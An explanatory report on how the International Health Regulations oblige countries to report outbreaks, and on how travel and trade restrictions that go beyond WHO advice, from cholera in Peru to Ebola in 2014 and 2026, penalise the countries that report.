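# Travel and trade restrictions that punish countries for reporting outbreaks, and what they imply for reporting AI incidents

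## What must a country report, and what was it promised in return?

The International Health Regulations (IHR), administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), are the binding international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that can cross borders. A government that finds a dangerous outbreak on its territory must tell WHO quickly, and in return other governments should restrict travel and trade with that country no more than the health risk warrants. Governments have often imposed stricter restrictions than that, so a country that reports promptly can lose visitors, exports and income that it might have kept by staying silent. This penalty gives the next government with an outbreak a reason to wait. States or companies asked to report dangerous failures of artificial intelligence could have the same reason to delay.

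The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, called States Parties, according to WHO's overview page of the same name. These are all 194 WHO members and two other countries. The current wording dates from 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196. A government may reject amendments and remain bound by the earlier wording.

### One outbreak, from the clinic to the Director-General

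If nurses in a rural district see more deaths from fever than they would expect for the time of year, they must report what they know at once. Officials at the next level up check the reports and, if the matter looks urgent, send them to the capital. National authorities then have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a table of duties and deadlines from the health charity Resolve to Save Lives. They assess it using a "decision instrument", a standard test in an annex to the Regulations.

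If the test indicates that the event may amount to an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It does so through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not the first case. A government can therefore legally take up to three days after the news reaches the capital, and the disease will have been spreading in the district for an unknown time before that.

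After first notifying WHO, a country must keep supplying laboratory results, counts of cases and deaths, the likely source and the control measures it has taken, under the full text accompanying WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). If officials know too little to complete the assessment, they should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision.

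An official who is tempted not to report an outbreak has to consider that WHO may hear of it anyway. WHO also relies on informal surveillance, meaning news stories, laboratories, travellers and online reports. When its staff pick up a rumour this way, they must first ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to reply and share whatever information it has. Other states should also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if an infected traveller arrives at their border. A government can refuse WHO's offer to help assess the event, but WHO should then share what it knows with other countries if the danger is large enough.

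In return, a country that notifies WHO gets some confidentiality. WHO may not make the information generally available to other states until the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO has confirmed international spread, containment looks unlikely to succeed or is beyond the country's means, or the movement of people and goods calls for immediate controls. WHO may then also tell the public, but only if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account. The arrangement protects a government best when its outbreak turns out to be small, because the confidentiality lapses in a grave outbreak, where the losses would be heaviest.

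WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General follows a formal procedure that also involves the committee. The affected government can present its views but cannot veto a declaration. Besides the medical evidence, the Director-General must consider the risk that the event will interfere with international traffic. Early declarations covered H1N1 influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, and Zika in 2016. The 2024 amendments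 added a more serious category, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which advise the affected country and all others on how to treat travellers, baggage, cargo and goods. They may call for checks or restrictions, or advise against them, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Resolve to Save Lives lists carrying out these recommendations among the obligations of states, but the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice", so the affected country cannot rely on others to follow them.

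### What each side gives

Under Article 2, the system's purpose is to control the international spread of disease in ways that fit the risk and "avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Early reports help control the spread, and avoiding unnecessary interference makes early reporting bearable for the reporting country.

WHO can also send experts, and outside assistance may shorten an outbreak and so reduce its cost. But an American expert committee judged in the National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) that medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than what a country loses to trade and travel sanctions. If that is right, aid cannot make up for those losses, and a reporting country depends mainly on other countries' restraint in imposing sanctions.

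The duty to notify falls on one government, with a deadline in hours, while restraint depends on nearly two hundred governments, each deciding for itself under pressure from its own public. Article 43 allows a state to go further than WHO advises, subject to conditions about evidence and necessity. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), a study of how states respond to WHO's declarations, describes the result as a commitment problem. All states gain if outbreaks come to light early, so all would like to promise not to overreact. But none can make that promise credible in advance, because its incentives change once an outbreak is under way, and the government deciding whether to report knows this.

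### The earlier rules and how states broke them

Governments sought this kind of bargain long before WHO existed. In the nineteenth century, migration and shipping carried cholera from India to Europe, and countries responded with inconsistent quarantines that held up trade while the disease spread anyway. In 1851, twelve European states met at the first International Sanitary Conference to agree on something better. They all wanted protection with as little disruption to trade as possible, but they could not agree on which measures were worthwhile because they disagreed about how disease spread.

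WHO's members adopted the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951 with the same double aim, and replaced them in 1969 with the International Health Regulations. Countries had to report six diseases under the 1969 version, and only cholera, plague and yellow fever after the amendments of 1973 and 1981, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional organisation for the Americas.

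For those diseases, the rules defined the exchange precisely. *Principles and Practice of Cholera Control* (de Araoz, Barua and colleagues, 1970), a WHO handbook, summarises for health officials how the 1969 rules applied to cholera. A government had to send WHO a telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of its first case. In return, the rules limited what other countries could do. They could keep a vaccinated traveller from the infected area under surveillance, or isolate an unvaccinated one, for at most five days. They could sample food on an arriving ship and refuse any that proved to be contaminated, but they could not require a rectal swab from anyone. The area could lose its infected status once ten days, twice the official incubation period, had passed since the last case, provided that control measures were in place and the disease had not spread to neighbouring areas.

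States broke both the duty to report and the promise made in return. The same handbook criticizes certain countries for suppressing information in 1970, the worst year of the cholera pandemic up to then. Some concealed outbreaks with vague language. According to the National Research Council, for example, officials in India reported cholera as gastroenteritis, and Caribbean countries passed off dengue as an unspecified "viral fever" for fear of losing tourists.

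Overreaction was at least as common. In 1965 cholera broke out in Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Soviet Uzbekistan. Thirty-three countries responded with measures stricter than the regulations allowed, according to Worsnop, who draws on the records of WHO's quarantine committee. Some demanded vaccination certificates, while others banned foodstuffs or turned away travellers from the affected countries. Governments could complain to the Director-General, but only Turkey ever did so formally. In 1970 it complained that Bulgaria and Romania were needlessly restricting its goods during a cholera outbreak.

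De Araoz and colleagues, cholera specialists at WHO, thought the solution was more openness. They argued that concealment rarely succeeded and that it bred distrust, which led to excessive precautions. They pointed to India, which reported cholera regularly and which other countries had rarely singled out for harsh restrictions, and to Japan, which was helping the Philippines fight the disease while the two countries continued to trade. These examples give the argument some support, but cholera in India was already familiar by 1970, and a country that reports the same disease every year causes little alarm. Two outbreaks in the 1990s, both of diseases that were unexpected where they struck, went very differently.

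### Peru in 1991 and India in 1994

On 29 January 1991 Peru's health ministry learned of a rise in stomach illness in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima. A field team identified cholera. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 patients and 66 people had died. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) describes how other countries responded. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru. Argentina banned its fish and called off a football match. Within two weeks of the outbreak's start the European Community had stopped buying Peruvian fish, a mainstay of the economy, and it later banned all imports from Peru. Yet investigators had never traced a cholera outbreak to commercially imported food, and WHO advised that countries should on no account restrict travel because of the disease.

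Peru lost an estimated $770 million or more in trade that year, and its tourist industry lost about $150 million. Governments did not cause all of these losses. The president of the country's chamber of tourism blamed news reports for the cancellation of half of all foreign bookings, and international regulations cannot stop tourists from changing their plans.

India's case began on 20 September 1994, when a hospital in Surat, in the western state of Gujarat, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia. Two died within a day. Microscopy showed bacteria resembling those that cause plague, but confirmation would take another week. Officials declared an outbreak without waiting for it. Up to half a million people fled the area. The government notified WHO, examined departing passengers who had symptoms and fumigated cargo at its ports, which met or exceeded the requirements of the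 rules.

WHO asked other countries not to restrict travel or trade, but Bangladesh closed its border crossings with India to people and goods before any laboratory had confirmed a case of plague. Within a week of the first reports, countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights. Several Gulf states refused Indian food, Italy embargoed all Indian goods, and Sweden cancelled its textile shipments. The official count eventually reached 876 cases, diagnosed from symptoms, and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and none in the big cities. An Indian institute later reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague.

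Most estimates of India's losses exceed $2 billion, according to Cash and Narasimhan, while GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, puts lost trade and tourism at about $1.7 billion. Both sums are very large relative to the outbreak. It is harder to say how much of the loss was a penalty for disclosure. Journalists had the story within three days of the first hospital admissions, so the Indian government could hardly have kept the outbreak quiet, and some importers stopped taking Indian goods before their own governments had announced any policy. India also lacked working diagnostic laboratories near the outbreak, so doctors counted anyone with suggestive symptoms as a case, and the totals alarmed people abroad.

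Peru and Viet Nam reported more confirmed cases of plague than India in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted travel or trade with either of them as a result. A report of plague was therefore not enough by itself to bring restrictions. The restrictions on India followed television pictures of people in masks fleeing a city. This is little comfort to a health minister, since nobody can tell in advance which report will lead to such pictures, and Cash and Narasimhan expected India's losses to discourage other governments from reporting outbreaks.

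### SARS and the wider duty to report

In 1995, the year after the plague scare, WHO's members called for a new version of the Regulations. The list of three diseases had become indefensible because it left out Ebola, HIV and any disease not yet identified. Early drafts replaced the list with general signs of danger, such as an unusually high death rate or a new syndrome. Another proposed sign was that an event might lead to trade or travel restrictions, so the drafters expected overreaction and made it a ground for reporting. Cash and Narasimhan saw a risk that requiring countries to report more kinds of outbreak would give others more occasions to close their borders.

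The revision was still unfinished when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown disease, emerged in China in late 2002 and spread abroad in 2003. China was slow to report it. The National Research Council concluded that the delay could have been catastrophic for the world if the virus had passed more easily between people. The existing Regulations did not require China to report SARS, because the duty to notify covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Countries had reported outbreaks late before, but SARS drew every government's attention to the problem at the same time.

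According to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health, WHO's members adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007. Governments must now report any event that may constitute an international emergency, whatever its origin or source, even if they don't yet know what the disease is. Worsnop lists the other main changes, which gave WHO the authority to declare an emergency, recommend how states should respond, use information from sources other than governments, and publicise both failures to report and excessive restrictions.

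The promise to reporting countries changed as well, but the gain is less clear. Nobody can write down in advance the maximum permissible response to an unknown disease, so the fixed ceilings of 1969 largely gave way to advice that the Director-General issues case by case. During the revision, experts consulted by WHO proposed a stronger safeguard, which would have let WHO forbid extreme measures until a panel had approved them. Cash and Narasimhan wondered in 2000 whether states would ever give WHO that power, and states did not. Some governments were unwilling to bind themselves to WHO's recommendations without exception. Under the 2005 rules, WHO gives other countries non-binding advice on how to respond, and Article 43 places conditions on any country that goes further.

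## What does Article 43 allow, and what happens when a state ignores it?

Article 43 lets a government adopt stricter measures than WHO advises if it has scientific grounds, interferes with travel and trade no more than necessary, and gives WHO its reasons. Unlike WHO's recommendations, these conditions are binding on every State Party. But the article does not define its most important terms, and a state that breaks it faces no penalty.

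### What the article requires

Under the current wording, which WHO circulated to governments in September 2024, a measure is "additional" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it achieves at least as much health protection as WHO's recommendations, as when a state bans travellers whom WHO would only screen. The second is that another article of the Regulations normally forbids it, as with inspecting goods in transit or requiring vaccination for entry. WHO's recommendations can differ between countries. *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), for example, sets out WHO's Ebola recommendations for separate groups of states according to the risk they face.

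Article 43 applies only to governments. An airline that cancels its flights does not breach it unless a state directed the decision or adopted it as its own. The article also covers only health measures, which the Regulations define as procedures to prevent the spread of disease or contamination. The definition excludes law enforcement and security measures. During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO asked some governments to justify their restrictions, and they replied that the measures were not "health-related". *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) rejects that reply as a misreading. Its detailed interpretation of Article 43 grew out of an April 2019 meeting of fourteen international lawyers in Stellenbosch, South Africa.

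Under the central test in paragraph 1, an additional measure must not restrict international traffic, or intrude on travellers, more than "reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection". It must also respond to a specific health risk or a declared emergency, and comply with the state's own law and its other international obligations.

Paragraph 2 requires a government to base its decision on scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to health, and any specific advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may use whatever information is available, including from WHO and other international bodies. The Regulations do not specify how much evidence is sufficient.

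Paragraphs 3 and 5 impose further duties if a measure significantly interferes with international traffic. That generally means refusing people or goods entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The state must inform WHO within 48 hours after the measure takes effect and supply its public health rationale and the relevant scientific information, which WHO shares with other states. It does not have to warn anyone beforehand. A draft from September 2004 would have required "scientific justifications", but by January 2005 negotiators had changed this to a "public health rationale". Habibi and colleagues suspect that the change lightened the burden of proof, although they argue that the rationale must still rest on the evidence listed in paragraph 2.

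After assessing this information, WHO may ask the state to reconsider, but paragraph 4 does not require the state to change or lift the measure. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal commentary on the latest Ebola restrictions, says instead that states must revise or remove a measure WHO finds unjustified. In June 2026, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told journalists in Kampala that countries restricting travel from Uganda should reconsider, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). He said that Uganda was reporting its Ebola outbreak openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the disease. Even a formal request under paragraph 4 would not have obliged those countries to lift the restrictions.

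Whether or not WHO makes a request, the state must review its measure within three months, taking account of WHO's advice and the criteria in paragraph 2. It need not publish the review, and it may keep the measure in place. Meanwhile, a country harmed by the measure can ask for consultations under paragraph 7, in which the two governments go over the evidence and look for a solution both can accept. Paragraph 8 adds that the article may apply to measures for travellers attending mass gatherings.

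### A 21-day entry ban put to the test

Suppose country A reports an outbreak of a haemorrhagic fever. People fall ill within 21 days of infection and are contagious only once they have symptoms. WHO advises A to screen departing passengers and other countries not to restrict travel. Country B still refuses entry to any foreigner who has been in A during the previous 21 days.

Alternatively, A could stop passengers with a fever from boarding, and B could take the contact details of everyone arriving from A, check on them daily for 21 days and isolate anyone who fell ill. This alternative is "reasonably available" only if A can run the screening and B has enough staff for the follow-up. A rich country with a few dozen such arrivals a day would struggle to argue that it could not manage the follow-up.

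To compare the two policies with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people would travel from A to B over three months, half of them are citizens of B, and one traveller in 5,000 is infected. That makes two infected travellers, one of them a foreigner. If exit screening catches a quarter of infected travellers, an average of 1.5 arrive. If follow-up then finds nine in ten of those before they infect anyone, B misses an average of 0.15 cases.

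Now suppose B bans foreigners and does not follow up its own returning citizens. The infected foreigner stays out, but B misses 0.75 cases among its citizens, five times as many as before. B does best by combining the ban with follow-up, which reduces missed cases to 0.075. Adding the ban to follow-up gives B roughly a one-in-thirteen chance of avoiding one missed case, and B must turn away 5,000 people to get it.

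Whether the ban is lawful depends mainly on what counts as an "appropriate" level of protection. If B may insist on the lowest risk it can achieve, follow-up alone falls short of B's chosen level and the ban passes the test. If the level of protection must be proportionate to the danger, the ban probably fails, because follow-up alone gives B nearly all of the benefit. The stated purpose of the Regulations, a response "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks", supports the second reading, but Article 43 does not settle the point.

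The disease matters as well. Suppose people could spread it before they felt ill, so that follow-up found only three in ten infected arrivals in time. B would then miss 1.05 cases with follow-up alone and 0.525 with the ban added. The ban would prevent seven times as many missed cases as before, which makes B's legal argument much better.

If country B keeps its ban on travellers from country A, it only has to send WHO its reasons within two days, hear any request to reconsider, discuss the evidence if A asks, and review the ban within three months. B can do all of this without easing the ban, and A may have lost a whole tourist season by the time of the review.

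### How much discretion do governments have?

Habibi and colleagues read Article 43 as a strict limit. They argue that "shall" makes the scientific assessment compulsory and that "and" requires a government to satisfy every item on the list in paragraph 2. On this reading, a government cannot cite general scientific principles and disregard WHO's advice. It also cannot treat WHO's silence as approval, because it can rely on WHO only where WHO has made a recommendation. They conclude that the article does not permit a measure if the government has neither sufficient evidence nor supporting information from a competent international body.

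The word "competent" comes from the French text, which has equal authority with the English. The English refers to information from "relevant" organisations, while the French would stop a government from relying on a body that has no mandate or expertise in health. Even on this strict reading, governments keep some room for judgment, because they must "base" their decisions on science, a looser requirement than the duty to "conform" found elsewhere in the Regulations.

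*Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* (Forman and Habibi, 2022) adds a test from human-rights law. Article 43 requires additional measures to respect a state's other international obligations, which for most states include human-rights treaties. Under widely accepted principles for applying those treaties, a government may limit people's rights only if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A government considering a ban would therefore have to weigh its health benefits against the harm to particular people, such as migrant workers stranded without jobs by a sudden border closure. Forman and Habibi also note that public anxiety and media coverage are not among the permitted grounds for a decision. Both helped write the Stellenbosch statement, so their article develops the strict reading but does not independently support it.

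Other lawyers think the strict reading infers too much from a few general words. Forman and Habibi summarise several of their arguments from 2020. Caroline Foster held that Article 43 leaves states a margin of judgment, consistent with the sovereign right to make health policy that the Regulations recognise elsewhere. Pedro Villarreal called the obligations "contingent" because their abstract wording makes them depend heavily on circumstances. Barbara von Tigerstrom and Kumanan Wilson warned against assuming that every COVID-19 travel restriction was illegal. They argued that some governments had designed their restrictions better than others, and that some lacked the capacity for less restrictive measures.

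These arguments are strongest in the first weeks of a new disease, when nobody yet knows how it spreads or how long it incubates. Forman and Habibi think the Regulations tend to exclude the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before the science is settled. But paragraph 2 expressly lets a government act on "available information" when the evidence is insufficient, so a lack of proof alone cannot make a measure unlawful.

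WHO's own advice also changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020 its Emergency Committee advised against travel restrictions. By February WHO accepted that short restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak, to give countries time to prepare. In July 2021 it recommended that countries poorly equipped to handle new variants take "a precautionary approach", with tighter restrictions for a limited time. Since governments must consider WHO's advice, among other factors, the same ban could have been harder to defend in January 2020 than in July 2021.

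The strict reading is much harder to dispute for a familiar disease such as Ebola. Scientists have studied Ebola for decades, and when WHO advises against travel restrictions, a government cannot plausibly claim to lack evidence or guidance. Gostin (2026) goes further in *Mother Nature Is Screaming*, an essay on that year's Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, writing that travel bans violate the Regulations. Gostin, who also contributed to the Stellenbosch statement, has a strong case against the Ebola bans, but the claim is too broad as a general rule because Article 43 allows a ban that meets its conditions.

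Nearly every country in the world restricted travel in the spring of 2020, but what governments do in a panic is poor evidence that they share a new reading of Article 43. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for reading treaties, later practice can guide interpretation if it shows that the parties agree on what the words mean. Habibi and colleagues also note a presumption that states do not intend to amend a treaty merely by how they behave. Forman and Habibi reject the idea that COVID-19 has made unqualified travel restrictions lawful in future outbreaks.

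Forman and Habibi's boldest claim is that a state imposing restrictions arguably has to support the economy and health response of the country it harms. They derive this from the general duty to collaborate in Article 44 and from a principle of solidarity, while conceding that the word "solidarity" did not then appear in the Regulations. The 2024 amendments have since added a commitment to promote "equity and solidarity". Even so, Article 44 requires states to collaborate only "to the extent possible", which falls far short of creating an enforceable debt.

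### What happens to a state that breaks the rule

The Regulations provide no fine, suspension or other sanction for breaking Article 43. They do include a procedure for disputes, but it can produce a decision only if both governments consent. The two governments must first negotiate or try mediation. If that fails, they may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, who tries to settle it. Binding arbitration is possible only if both states have accepted it, which they can do before a dispute arises.

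WHO cannot sue either. Its disputes with states over the Regulations go to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, many of which may have imposed similar restrictions.

Habibi and colleagues found no public record, up to 2020, of any state using these procedures against additional health measures, and no court or tribunal had yet interpreted Article 43. Harmed countries may have had complaints but not pursued them, because a government in the middle of an outbreak may need aid from the country that imposed the ban, and a ruling would probably arrive after the ban had ended.

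That leaves publicity, which requires someone to keep a reliable record. Habibi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neither WHO nor any other international organisation systematically published details of the measures states adopted. WHO had some form of tool for tracking them, but the public could not use it.

The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how incomplete official information can be. WHO recommended from the start against closing borders or restricting travel. It later surveyed governments about the first three months, and 56 national health authorities replied. Two said they had refused entry to travellers from affected countries, and six said they had restricted animals or goods. According to press reports, up to 20 countries banned pigs and pork from North America. The two sets of figures are compatible because most governments never answered the survey, but a government worried about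 its reputation could easily have kept itself out of WHO's count by not replying.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations, several of which would have reduced the discretion that Article 43 leaves to states. One would have had WHO recommend that a state withdraw or modify a disproportionate measure, and given the state two weeks to comply. Governments did not adopt it or any other new limit on the measures a state may impose.

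The only substantive changes are in paragraph 7, on consultations. A harmed country can now request consultations through the Director-General instead of approaching the other government alone, and the Director-General may help the two sides talk. Both governments must keep what they tell each other confidential unless they agree otherwise. The Director-General's involvement could help a small country get a hearing from a large one. Confidentiality may encourage a government to admit that its evidence is weak, but it also prevents the harmed country from publicising the admission.

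Governments also disagreed about how to supervise compliance with the Regulations as a whole. The United States and the European Union wanted a body with a sharper focus on compliance. The amendments instead created a committee of all States Parties that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must operate in a "non-punitive" manner. The committee is required to meet only once every two years, so it is little help to a country facing sudden flight suspensions.

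Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes, and they can withdraw their rejections later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected on political grounds. The rejections make little difference to Article 43, because the earlier wording has the same scientific test, 48-hour notice and three-month review.

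### Does Article 43 still bind the United States?

In May 2026 the United States barred foreigners from entering if they had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan during the previous 21 days. It had already announced its departure from WHO, so it matters whether the Regulations still applied to it.

The US government gave notice on 22 January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and exactly a year later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that it had left. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis published around the same time, disputes this. WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if the country had met its financial obligations for the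 current fiscal year, but by January 2026 it owed at least $133 million. WHO's other members also seem to doubt that the United States has left. Gostin, who attended the Assembly in May 2026, reports that they declined to acknowledge the withdrawal and issued a statement describing the United States as a member.

If the United States is still a member of WHO, the Regulations plainly bind it. If it has left, this is less certain, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026) treats the question as open. But a country can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are. The US government's conduct also suggests that it did not expect withdrawal to release it from the Regulations. In July 2025, six months after giving notice, it rejected the 2024 amendments, and HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*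 (2025) explained that they would otherwise have become binding regardless of the withdrawal.

Gostin concludes that the United States is still bound by all of the International Health Regulations except the 2024 changes, and that is the better view. The US entry ban therefore had to meet the conditions of Article 43, although no one could compel the government to defend it before a tribunal.

### Bans on goods

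A country whose exports are banned because of an outbreak can also turn to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which have a stronger enforcement procedure than the Regulations. The Regulations leave states free to use the dispute systems of other international organisations.

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures governs import restrictions that protect people from contaminated food or from diseases carried by animals, plants and their products. Its main test closely resembles Article 43. A restriction must be based on scientific principles and sufficient evidence, and it must not limit trade more than necessary to achieve the level of protection the importing country considers appropriate. To prove that a restriction limits trade too much, a complaining country must identify another measure that is reasonably available, achieves the same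 protection and is significantly less restrictive. If the evidence is insufficient, the importing country may act provisionally on the information it has, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Outside this agreement, the WTO's general rules prohibit most import bans but allow those necessary to protect health.

A government accused of breaking these rules cannot prevent a panel from hearing the case. If it loses and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the other country to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. The import bans on Peru and India came before the WTO opened in 1995. Today Peru would have a good case against a ban on its fish, since WHO has not documented any significant cholera outbreak caused by commercially imported food. Countries that banned pork imports in 2009 would also have struggled to defend their bans, because WHO,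 the WTO and the two main international bodies for food and animal health had jointly stated that pork products could not transmit the virus.

Trade law still offers little to a country in the middle of an outbreak. Cases commonly take more than a year, and a successful complaint normally ends the restriction without compensating the country for sales already lost. After the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, a losing government could block a ruling by appealing to it, because it could no longer hear cases. The agreement on sanitary measures protects goods, not travellers, and the WTO's rules on services leave governments largely free to decide who may enter, so a country that mainly loses visitors still has to rely on Article 43.

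## How were countries that reported Ebola treated in 2014 and 2026?

The two largest Ebola epidemics on record struck West Africa from 2013 to 2016 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. In both, WHO advised other governments against barring travellers from the affected countries, but many did so anyway. In the second epidemic, Uganda reported its first cases promptly and stopped the virus from spreading within weeks, but more than five months after Uganda's last case, the United States still refused entry to foreigners who had recently been there.

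### What states did in 2014

The West African epidemic began in a Guinean village in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By January 2016, WHO had counted 28,602 confirmed, probable or suspected cases and 11,301 deaths. When WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, it told the affected countries to screen departing travellers for fever and to stop patients and their contacts from going abroad. It advised all other countries against general travel bans. It did not recommend that they screen arriving passengers, but it asked those that did to share what they learned.

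For *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) searched online for the travel rules of all 196 States Parties between 9 March and 8 April 2015. They looked first for official websites, then for travel and news sites. If the information was missing or contradictory, they emailed one of the country's embassies. They obtained usable information for 187 states.

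Forty-three of these states (23%) refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 (8%) imposed other substantial restrictions. Of those 15, eight required a medical certificate showing that the traveller was not infected, six quarantined everyone arriving from the affected countries, and Kazakhstan barred citizens of those countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. In all, 58 states, nearly a third, went further than WHO advised.

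Most of the countries that banned entry were in Africa and the Americas. Eighteen of the 44 African states with usable data had a ban, as did 15 of the 35 in the Americas, many of them small Caribbean islands. Romania was the only one of the 53 states in WHO's European region to have one. Poorer countries were somewhat more likely to ban entry, with 26 of 98 low-income and lower-middle-income states doing so, against 10 of 55 high-income ones. A small island with few isolation beds may have had no workable alternative, but Australia, Canada and Saudi Arabia could not easily have justified their bans that way.

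Some of the restrictions made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a doctor's certificate that a visitor was free of Ebola. But people can fall ill up to 21 days after infection, and a laboratory test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, so a doctor could in good faith certify an infected traveller as free of Ebola. Iraq required certificates from almost everyone who had visited an affected country but exempted holders of diplomatic passports.

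Rhymer and Speare based the figure of 58 on recorded rules and did not check how border officials applied them. They searched seven months after the declaration, when cases were falling and some governments had already relaxed their restrictions, so they probably missed bans from the autumn of 2014. Their sources also varied in quality. They found 26 of the 43 entry bans on government websites, 13 on travel websites, three on news sites and one in an embassy's email.

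The study also defines entry bans broadly. It counts Australia, which suspended visa applications from citizens of the affected countries and later extended its restrictions to other foreigners who had been there, but insisted that these measures were not a travel ban. A state that exceeds WHO's advice has not necessarily broken the Regulations, because Article 43 permits stricter measures under certain conditions. The study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many states departed from WHO's advice in early 2015, but not of how many acted unlawfully.

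### Canada changes sides

On 31 October 2014, Canada stopped processing visa applications from foreigners who had been in an Ebola-affected country during the previous three months. Three months is more than four times Ebola's longest incubation period. Canadians returning from the same countries could still enter, although they could also have been infected. Canada's public health agency rated the risk of Ebola spreading in the country as very low.

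WHO asked Canada to justify the measure in a conference call on 9 November. Canadian officials replied that it was not a general ban, since people who already held visas could still travel. A senior WHO official accepted that description, but Isabelle Nuttall, WHO's director for alert and response, said the measure violated the spirit of the Regulations. Canada kept it in place for thirteen months.

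Canada had faced a travel warning in 2003, when WHO advised against travel to Toronto during the SARS outbreak. By one estimate, the advisory cost the city about $2 billion and led to 28,000 layoffs. Ontario's health minister, Tony Clement, flew to Geneva to protest. Canada then championed the 2005 revision of the Regulations, including the limits on excessive restrictions. By 2014 Clement was a member of the federal cabinet and defended the visa suspension, arguing that Canada was a sovereign nation with a duty to protect its citizens.

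Few governments can have understood the harm done by travel restrictions better than Canada's. Its conduct in 2014 is therefore evidence against the hope that countries that have suffered from restrictions will hesitate to impose them. It also fits Worsnop's account of a commitment problem, in which governments sincerely want a rule against overreaction but stop wanting it when the outbreak is in another country.

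### Airlines, aid workers and the local economy

Some airlines also suspended flights to the region. British Airways stopped flying to Liberia and Sierra Leone in August 2014, while Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc continued. Air France stopped serving Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, after the French government recommended it. Rhymer and Speare use France as their example of a country that fully adopted WHO's advice, and its rules for arriving passengers did follow that advice. But a survey of entry rules can miss other government actions that help cut a country off, such as the recommendation to Air France.

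The restrictions also hampered the fight against the disease. Visa refusals held up 165 Cuban medical workers and a team from WHO's outbreak response network. In January 2015 the Emergency Committee expressed deep concern that more than forty states had imposed measures beyond those it had advised. It warned that such measures kept relief workers out, delayed food and medical equipment, and caused economic hardship. The warning did not include an estimate of that hardship, which would be hard to calculate because the epidemic itself was closing markets and keeping people from work.

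Unlike Canada, the United States kept admitting travellers from West Africa, though it directed them to a few large airports. It did so even after a man who had flown in from Liberia became the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the country, in September 2014, and two nurses who treated him in Dallas caught the virus. Thomas Frieden, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, argued that isolating the affected countries would make everyone less safe, since governments might hide cases to avoid the economic damage. In 2026 the CDC issued the first entry ban of the new epidemic.

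### Two cases in Kampala

On 15 and 16 May 2026 Uganda reported two confirmed cases of Ebola in its capital, Kampala. Both patients had travelled from Congo and had no apparent connection with each other, which suggested that many more people were infected there. By then officials had recorded eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, a province in north-eastern Congo. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment.

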